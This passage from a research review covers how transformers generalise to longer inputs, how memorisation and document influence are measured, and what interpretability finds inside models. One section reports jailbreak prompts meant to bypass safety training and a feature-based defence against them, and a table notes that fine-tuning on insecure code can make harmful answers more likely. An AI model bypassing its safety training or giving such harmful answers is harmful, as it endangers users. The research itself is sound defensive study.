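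Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. They used a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition and then add, subtract or compare the counts. For example, a program can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s by counting both and comparing. The learner chooses roughly the simplest transformer that is right on every input up to length n/2. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length n. The proof relies on the fact that only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be candidates, and each wrong one is ruled out once the training inputs are long enough to include one it gets wrong.

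The theory also explains why copying strings with repeated symbols is hard. A count up to N takes about log₂ N bits, so a fixed number of counts can carry only a small multiple of log₂ N bits from the first half of an input to the second. For a string of 1,000 binary symbols, each count carries about 10 bits, but an exact copy needs all 1,000 bits.

The guarantee gives no minimum length for the training inputs, and real training uses a sample of inputs and may not find the simplest solution. Its predictions have still been fairly accurate. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 simple formal languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages that have C-RASP programs and failed on the four that do not.

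*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do by training transformers on inputs of up to size 32 and testing them on inputs of up to size 256. C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of 16 outcomes, more than any other theory. It wrongly predicted success on two tasks about nested brackets and failure on a task that needs the copying circuit. The last error occurred because the paper used a plain version of C-RASP. The version with access to neighbouring positions can express forms of the circuit.

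*Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the conjecture. Zhou and colleagues had chosen their tasks by hand, so Cheng generated 1,382 short RASP-L programs automatically and trained transformers on a sample of them. Every model was perfect at the training lengths, but none produced a fully correct output at other lengths. In 13 per cent of cases the model wrote the right answer but did not stop. However, all of Cheng's training sequences had 21 to 30 symbols. Zhou and colleagues trained on every length from 1 upwards, and found that counting did not generalise to longer sequences at all when the training sequences were all the same length. Cheng's narrow range may therefore have failed to meet the conjecture's condition that training data be varied, though the results do show that a short program is not enough by itself for a model to generalise to other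 lengths.

### Checking long plans

Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, applied the theory to a more practical task. A transformer reads a starting state, a list of actions and a goal, and judges whether the plan is valid. In one domain, the actions add colours to bags or remove colours from them. Under strict rules, a plan may add a colour to a bag only if it is absent and remove it only if it is present. Loose rules also allow redundant actions, which have no effect.

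As Sarrof and colleagues explain, counting is enough under the strict rules, because a colour is in the bag if the plan has added it more often than removed it. Under the loose rules, counting can give the wrong answer. After "add red, add red, remove red", red has been added more often than removed, but the bag is empty. The model has to find the last action that affected red, and no C-RASP program can do this in general.

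The transformers were trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions. On plans of 181 to 200 actions, with the number of objects held fixed, they were 99.3 per cent accurate under the strict rules and 63.5 per cent accurate under the loose ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

A transformer's accuracy can depend as much on how a task is worded as on the task itself. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. With one "press" action per light, the transformers did no better than chance at checking plans, even plans of the lengths seen in training. When each action also included the current state of the lights it affected, they were nearly perfect on both short and long plans. The second wording gives the model information that it would otherwise have to track. These experiments did not test whether the transformers could construct plans.

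### Remedies

Better position schemes help, but none works on every task. Altabaa and colleagues tried nine and found that different tasks needed different ones. For brackets nested to any depth, only one of the 27 combinations of scheme and model size worked, and it used no position vectors.

Zhou and colleagues instead changed the format of the task. For addition, they put matching letters in front of digits in the same place, so that 54 + 37 became "a5b4 + a3b7", and had the model write the answer starting with the units digit. After training on sums of more than about 40 digits, most runs were perfect on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Models that used the letters but wrote the answer in the usual order did well on random sums but failed on sums with long carries, as a model using the carry shortcut described earlier would. Training on more sums with long carries largely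 fixed these failures.

Writing out intermediate steps can turn one long computation into many short ones. Without these steps, the parity models of Zhou and colleagues did no better than chance on strings only five symbols longer than those in training. When the models wrote the running parity and used letters to mark positions, every model trained on strings of up to 40 symbols was perfectly accurate on strings of 50. But written steps made results worse when the task was to find the most common symbol in a string, because the steps were harder to produce than the answer.

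Altabaa and colleagues found that the 2025 model GPT-5, when allowed to reason in writing, solved most of their tasks up to size 128. This is not a strict length test, because the lengths in its training data are unknown. Large models also still fail larger versions of some puzzles. In Sudoku experiments, *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) summarised the reasoning at intervals, which kept each segment close to the length used in training while the total reasoning grew by orders of magnitude. This method avoids long inputs but does not make the model better at handling them.

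Changes to training also help. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) derived guarantees in which using longer training strings can be exponentially more efficient than using more strings. But training for more steps can worsen results on long texts. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), performance on these texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Removing weight decay delayed the peak and raised the best score on a long-text benchmark by 55 per cent, although weight decay usually helps in grokking. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also reduced the decline.

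### A missing rule or a fault with positions

Some failures occur mainly because the model does not find the right place in the input. When Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models to write out the steps of parity, the models got even the early steps wrong on longer strings. Each step only updates a running answer with one bit, which the models did correctly at the training lengths, so they were probably failing to locate the bit. Padding the inputs to equalise their length and the relevant distances reduced the errors but did not remove them. Anil and colleagues mainly blame distraction by irrelevant tokens.

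In another experiment, Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s, so neither new positions nor longer inputs could affect the results. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it. They had apparently learned the answer for each count they had seen rather than a rule for odd and even.

The results on plans about coloured bags support the same conclusion. The strict and loose versions used the same type of model, position scheme and plan lengths, but the models handled longer plans reliably only in the strict version. A fault with positions would have affected both versions, so the models that failed on the loose version had most likely not learned a general way to find the last relevant action. Without a control of this kind, failure on longer inputs is not good evidence that a model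 has failed to learn a general rule.

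## What large models store word for word, and which documents shape their answers

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the training data and knew what they had left out. They rarely have that control over a large language model. Such a model trains on trillions of tokens, so almost any test question may resemble something in its data. Researchers can still measure how much training text a trained model has stored, and estimate which documents affected its answer to a particular question.

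### Three measures of memorisation

The most common measure of memorisation is extraction. A researcher takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. If it does, the passage counts as memorised. This test may also count passages that the model produces because they are easy to predict.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a model reproduces text without having memorised it. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation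 was therefore ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

Counterfactual memorisation compares models that trained on a document with models that did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document x as

average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

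where accuracy is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. They trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from the other 300. One news report about a suspended student scored 0.28, meaning that models predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens correctly if they had trained on it.

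Extraction and counterfactual memorisation give different results for text that follows a template. Two nearly identical articles about stock options scored below 0.04 on counterfactual memorisation, because removing one of them from the training data makes little difference when the model has seen many others like it. If a model recited such an article, the article would still count as memorised under the extraction test.

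Training hundreds of copies of a large model would cost too much. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a check that avoids this by comparing the probability of a continuation after its own opening with its probability after random openings. For example, "John Doe" may be a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by" simply because the name is common. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences that extraction would label as memorised failed this check. The check's scores correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation on 50 passages, so it is only a rough substitute.

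A third approach measures stored information in bits. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions mean shorter codes. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) compares the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 80, the trained model has memorised 20 bits of it. A reference model that can calculate 2¹⁰⁰ needs few bits to encode its 31 digits, so a trained model's ability to produce them would hardly count as memorisation.

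This measure can differ from extraction in both directions. In one case, Morris and colleagues could extract none of the training passages they tried, but they could still tell training passages from unseen ones by their loss. Their score was 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. The model had stored enough to give its training passages a lower loss but not enough to reproduce them. When they trained models on very large datasets, the extraction rate for training passages fell to almost exactly the rate for unseen text, because the passages they could still extract were ones the models could predict without having stored them.

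### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues trained transformers on random data to separate storage from generalisation. Each sequence had 64 tokens, picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can encode one in fewer bits only by storing it.

As the researchers added training sequences, the amount each model stored rose to a ceiling. For models with 100,000 to 20 million weights, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights could store about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each weight raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

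The number of bits per weight depends on the set-up. Song and Ye used the same method to get their figure of 0.785 for small arithmetic transformers, and Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 for language models.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about seven terabytes, or about 1,900 times the model's capacity. The real ratio is probably higher, because seven terabytes is less than half a byte per token and a token usually contains several characters. The model has capacity for only about 0.002 bits per training token, so it cannot be a copy of its training text.

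However, a model can spread its capacity unevenly. Suppose a novel has 200,000 tokens and the model needs three bits per token to store what it could not otherwise predict. Storing the novel then takes 600,000 bits, and the same model would have room for 48,000 such novels if it stored nothing else. The model could therefore store many popular books word for word despite the low average.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with duplicates removed. A model's loss on unseen text rose as the amount of training text approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the text exceeded it. This is the double descent described in the section on theory. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this sharing leads to generalisation.

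Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, dispute that a model must fill its memory before it can generalise. They trained small transformers on half of all the strings allowed by an artificial grammar. Encoding a string takes 35.4 bits with no knowledge of the grammar and 20.9 bits with perfect knowledge. Early in training, the models' figures for training strings and unseen strings fell together towards 20.9. Later, the larger models' figures dropped below 20.9 for training strings and rose for unseen ones, so these models had generalised first and memorised afterwards.

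With this grammar, memorising early would have helped the models little. Half of the possible strings were in the training data, so knowing which ones would save only one further bit per string, while the grammar saves 14.5. The two studies also differ in design, since Morris and colleagues compare models trained on different amounts of data, while Wang and colleagues follow each model through training. A model that keeps training on the same small dataset could learn general patterns first and then fill its spare capacity with individual passages.

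### Books in open and deployed models

Cooper and colleagues also examined whole books in Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download. They paired books from its training data with newer books by the same authors. For each pair, they found the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token passage of the newer book's own prose, and counted a passage of the older book as memorised only if its probability was higher.

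For *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to a typical probability of 38 per cent for each token. Passages above it covered 68.5 per cent of the novel. But a passage with that probability would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing once. Only 12.3 per cent of the book could be recovered within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and appears within a realistic number of attempts. They found practically no memorisation of another of the four books they tested.

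Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained long, nearly word-for-word passages of some books from deployed commercial models. These passages covered almost all of a few books, but most experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. For training data as a whole, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates ranging from 0.1 to 10 per cent of sequences, and notes that a model may have memorised a text even if attempts to extract it fail.

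### How models gain and lose memorised text

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines how this storage develops in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints and training data. It compares passages that the finished model could continue correctly for 32 tokens with passages that were repeated a similar number of times but that the model could not recite. Some of the recited passages occurred more than five times in the training data, and others five times or fewer.

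In the billion-weight version, the loss on frequent memorised passages began to differ from the loss on comparison passages after 256 steps. For rare memorised passages, this happened after about 1,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80 per cent of the tokens in the memorised passages. Its score on a grammar test levelled off at around the same time. Memorisation and basic grammar therefore developed together, which is further evidence against a strict order between them.

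Eichin and colleagues then used gradients to estimate how training on other text affected each passage. Updates from other text tended to raise the loss on the frequent memorised passages, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep them. Such updates had almost no effect, on average, on the rare ones, which may be why the model could retain them after so few exposures. The researchers also removed most of the recitation by setting a tiny share of the weights to zero, with little effect on other text.

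These results come from 32 passages per group and from simulated updates at saved checkpoints. The researchers selected passages that the finished model could recite, so the study cannot show how many others the model learned and then lost. They also failed to reproduce 10 to 20 per cent of the passages that earlier work had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. A strict word-for-word test can therefore miss text that a model has stored almost completely.

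### Influence functions

Knowing what a model can recite does not explain how it answers a question that no document contains. For that, researchers want to know how the answer would change if they removed a document from the training data. Retraining the model once for each document is impossible at this scale, so they estimate the change with influence functions. If f is the loss on an answer, removing document *i* changes it by approximately

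(1/N) q · H⁻¹gᵢ

where N is the number of training documents, q is the gradient of f and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on document *i*. A positive result means that the loss on the answer would rise without the document, so the document helped. H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the training loss curves as the weights change.

Without H⁻¹, this would be the dot product that gives the side effect of a single training step. H⁻¹ accounts for the other documents, which would still influence the weights after one was removed. Suppose a model has two weights, both gradients are (1, 1), and the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Each weight contributes 1 to the plain dot product, but including H⁻¹ reduces the first weight's contribution to 0.1. The other documents strongly constrain that weight, so removing one document hardly moves it.

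H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so researchers use simplified versions. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

### Documents behind facts and documents behind reasoning

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied influence functions to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked five million pre-training documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations, and the models wrote out their working.

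The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer to each question, also counting cases where separate documents contained the separate steps:

| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained the answer to a step, but these ranked below the top 500. The highly ranked documents often contained similar calculations with other numbers. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included a formula or computer code for calculating slopes.

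A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did most control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from many documents rather than retrieving the answers.

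Ruis and colleagues considered whether the models had instead copied from rare documents outside the sample. They think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially as the documents they found were clearly relevant. One result does not fit the idea that influence is spread across many documents. In the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, though the researchers say this may be noise. The analysis also covered only the feed-forward weights, not attention, and left out the fine-tuning data.

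### Checking influence by retraining

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies, including that of Ruis and colleagues, did not verify that high-scoring documents had the properties relevant to the answer. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, and retrained. For questions that only the original model got right, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences as influential.

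For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set. The figure was at most 30 per cent for words such as "himself" and at most 35 per cent for facts. A standard word-matching search scored 100 per cent on the "himself" sentences. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names.

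Influence functions can therefore miss documents that state the answer, so the table's low figures for reasoning are weaker evidence against retrieval. The contrast with factual questions is harder to dismiss, because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both. But the method's accuracy may differ between facts and arithmetic, as it did between grammatical constructions.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that models learn from related documents. The researchers trained models with about 67 million weights on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside every sentence that matched a filter for it, used influence functions to pick 60,000 of the remaining sentences, and retrained the models without those 60,000.

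Removing the influential sentences for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing similar random sentences did. This held for every phenomenon in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences picked for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points. The influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test questions than random ones did, but they met some of the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. The models were therefore learning about a construction from sentences with related structure. Accuracy generally fell most on phenomena that the models had not learned well before the removal. The experiment covered grammar, not mathematics.

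### Shared procedures and rules

Tracing can provide evidence against copying. Ruis and colleagues found that the same documents helped with many slope questions, which suggests that the model used something the questions had in common. If it had answered a question by reciting a stored solution, documents containing that solution should have had a large influence on that question and little on others.

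That common element need not be a rule. Suppose a model learned to add from thousands of worked sums, but used a shortcut that ignores carries passing through nines. The worked sums would influence all its answers, just as they would if it had learned to carry correctly. A model that interpolated between similar sums would also draw on many documents. Influence functions estimate which documents made an answer more likely, not what the model computes to produce it.

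## Inside large language models: general methods, shortcuts and quick guesses

Researchers examine the vectors and components inside a model to find out what it computes. They could work out almost the whole algorithm in the one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, but in a language model with billions of weights they usually trace only the parts that matter for one kind of question.

### How researchers trace a computation

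A probe is a simple formula, usually linear, that researchers fit to predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) fitted probes to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, as it processed questions such as "226 − 68 =". The probes predicted the answer accurately only from the vectors at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the model.

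A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the model's computation. They can ablate a component, as Nanda and colleagues did with the modular-addition circuit, or copy part of the computation from one prompt into another, a method called activation patching. Suppose they run the model on "226 − 68 =" but replace one component's output with its output for "21 + 17 =". If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the answer depends on that component.

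Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore trained a substitute that is easier to interpret for the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released by Anthropic in 2024. The substitute has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the features affect one another and the output. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by suppressing or replacing the same features in the original model.

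In the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore combined two facts in a single pass, although the graph also contained shortcuts that bypassed the Texas features.

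Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation from such graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why information moved from one position to another.

### Three studies of addition

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three open models with six to eight billion weights. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was correct 80.5 per cent of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. The researchers found that each model represents a number *a* partly by its size and partly by angles of 360° × *a*/T, with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this representation a helix, because a point traces a helix when it moves steadily along a line while going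 round a circle.

As in the modular-addition circuit, adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum, less whole turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The part that represents size can rule out 195.

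To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its internal vector for the first number with the best-fitting helix. At the best layer, the replacement raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original vector and 3.09 for a polynomial fit of the same size. Attention moves the two numbers' helices to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so they know its inputs and output but not how it works.

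Nikankin and colleagues studied two of the same models, as well as Llama 3 8B and 70B, on all four arithmetic operations and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the question and raise the scores of suitable answers. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, while others respond to properties such as an even first number. No neuron determines the answer alone, but many of them slightly raise the score of 158, which ends up highest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

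In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and late layers were enough for correct arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a recognisable pattern. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on questions that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and had less effect on other questions. When the model got a question wrong, it still had relevant neurons, but their combined contribution to the right answer was weaker.

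Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum as near 92. The other uses a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and gives the sum's last digit, 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method never carries a digit. It gives the right answer if the estimate is within five of the true sum, and a worse estimate would typically make the answer wrong by ten.

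The same last-digit feature is active in very different text, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model was therefore using a component for addition in a text that never mentions addition, which memorised sums would not explain.

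### One method or several

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 is active once in every ten numbers, so it can take its input from the helix's angle with period 10. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 depends on size, which the helix also encodes. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons as combinations of these periodic and linear parts, and the descriptions preserved about 75 per cent of the performance. The helix represents the numbers, the heuristics are the operations that individual neurons perform on it, and the two paths in Claude group similar operations by what they contribute to the answer.

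Researchers still disagree about whether this amounts to an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the model first computes a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the answer to the combined effects of many independent rules, and regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. In GPT-J, the helix fitted to the sum is evidence that the model computes this intermediate result. However, the helix had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the method they describe may be one of several that the model uses together. For other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix explained less than a standard statistical summary of the same vectors. About 45 per cent of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B mattered for only one of the four arithmetic operations.

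All three studies used short numbers, which most of the models read as single tokens, and none found a rule that adds numbers of any length. On 4,999 + 3,001, a rough estimate would have to be within five of 8,000, so Claude's two paths would not be enough unless the model also split the numbers into parts. But the method generalises, because it applies the same few operations to many pairs of numbers and in unrelated contexts.

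The neurons in the final heuristic mechanism also appeared gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-6.9B's training, with no sudden transition. At each checkpoint, those already present accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the total contribution from heuristic neurons. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, such as the memorised answers that come before grokking.

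### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A model can predict well without having learned the law that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. On held-out systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the next position.

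The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. To test whether the transformer had learned Newton's law or only how to predict orbits, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. They reasoned that a model that already relied on the law should learn this from little data, but its predictions were poor. They then searched for formulas that matched the predicted strength of the force, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, the search found the right law every time.

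Researchers found that models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello usually predicted legal moves. When they fine-tuned one to write out the board, the board it wrote was often wrong but still allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. Training a model to predict the next move rewards it for tracking which moves are legal, and two different boards can allow the same moves.

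Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure on orbits largely to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The vectors for these tokens start out random, so the model begins with no information about which bins are close together in space. Even after the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe of the vectors recovered only 86 per cent of the variation in position. In simpler experiments on waves, a model with ten times as many bins needed about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map of space.

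Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training so that small errors would not build up. Models that could look far back along an orbit then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. Models that saw only the most recent positions developed representations of Newton's force. This is possible because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

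and the force determines the acceleration. The result refutes the idea that transformers cannot learn such a law, but the researchers already knew which law they wanted and chose a restriction that suited it. All the orbits in their simplified data also had the same central mass, whereas the masses varied in the original experiment.

A second reply is that the test itself is unreliable, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but fitted linear probes to the trained model without changing it. The probes recovered the inverse-square relationship in unfamiliar systems with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 for tests that adapted the model. During fine-tuning, the model stopped using quantities that change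 along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

However, the probe result does not show that the model uses the force to predict the next position. Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning partly because many different quantities may be readable from the same vectors, and a probe cannot identify which of them the model uses. Their experiment shows that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee that a model will apply the underlying law to a new task, but it is much weaker evidence that the law was absent from the model.

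### Features on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that an input is far from its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Prompts with small typos, and "jailbreak" prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, activated more features than ordinary prompts. The paper interprets the extra features as spurious concepts that interfere with the computation.

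It uses this effect to measure how unusual a prompt is, then fine-tunes the model to bring its internal vectors closer to those for normal prompts. This makes the model much more resistant to attacks without reducing its general reasoning ability, which suggests that the measure captures something relevant. But the number of active features also depends on the autoencoder. An autoencoder fitted to ordinary text may need more features to describe an unusual vector even if the model is processing the input correctly.

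### Switches between checkpoints

A model's internal methods also change during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed these changes through behaviour, with questions on which a shallow pattern and a more general method give different answers. They used two families of open models with published checkpoints: OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion. Six of their eight kinds of test use only a prompt, and the last two fine-tune the checkpoint first:

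| Test | Example | Shallow response | General response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Examples label praise "negative" and criticism "positive"; the model then labels new praise | "Positive" | "Negative" |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems whose answers are all 83, then one whose answer is 16 | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | 32 calculations with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, then 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
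| Surprising truths | "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", after obvious truths and falsehoods | False | True |
| Intuitive answers | A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer | The tempting answer | The right answer |
| Hidden identity | About 90 to 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question about another fact | Treats the facts separately | Identifies the person and answers |
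| Unnamed functions and cities | Fine-tuning on a function's inputs and outputs or a city's distances from other cities | Cannot identify it | Identifies it |
| Insecure code | Fine-tuning on code with security flaws, then general questions | Other answers stay the same | Harmful answers become more likely |

For most of the prompt tests, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers and counted the general one as correct. On the test with successive answers, OLMo 3 32B scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Other tests showed similar swings. From two trillion tokens onwards, the model named Adolf Hitler from the biographical facts about 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him varied between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints. There were only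 five questions per person, so a consistent change on one of them moves this accuracy by 20 points.

The same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

Larger models gave the general answer more often. On a letter-counting test with repeated answers, OLMo 3 7B stayed near 0 per cent throughout pre-training. The large models still switched, but mostly on harder tasks.

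### Possible explanations for the switches

Wen and colleagues considered several ordinary explanations:

- **Noisy evaluation.** Accuracy on ten common datasets, including mathematics problems and general knowledge, was stable across the same checkpoints.
- **Badly formatted answers.** Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers avoids this problem, except in the identity test, where the model writes its own.
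- **An all-or-nothing score.** The difference between the two answers' probabilities also swung.
- **Too little training.** The models had trained on 9 to 90 times the budget that a standard rule recommends for their size, and the switches continued after trillions of tokens.
- **Unstable updates.** One further training step hardly changed the probabilities, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

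Two of these checks are not fully conclusive. Probabilities can exaggerate a modest internal change. If the right answer's score minus the tempting wrong answer's score falls from +2 to −2, the right answer's share of their combined probability drops from 88 to 12 per cent. Many training steps also separate two checkpoints, so small changes in the same direction could add up. Neither point explains why the behaviour returns to its earlier level so soon.

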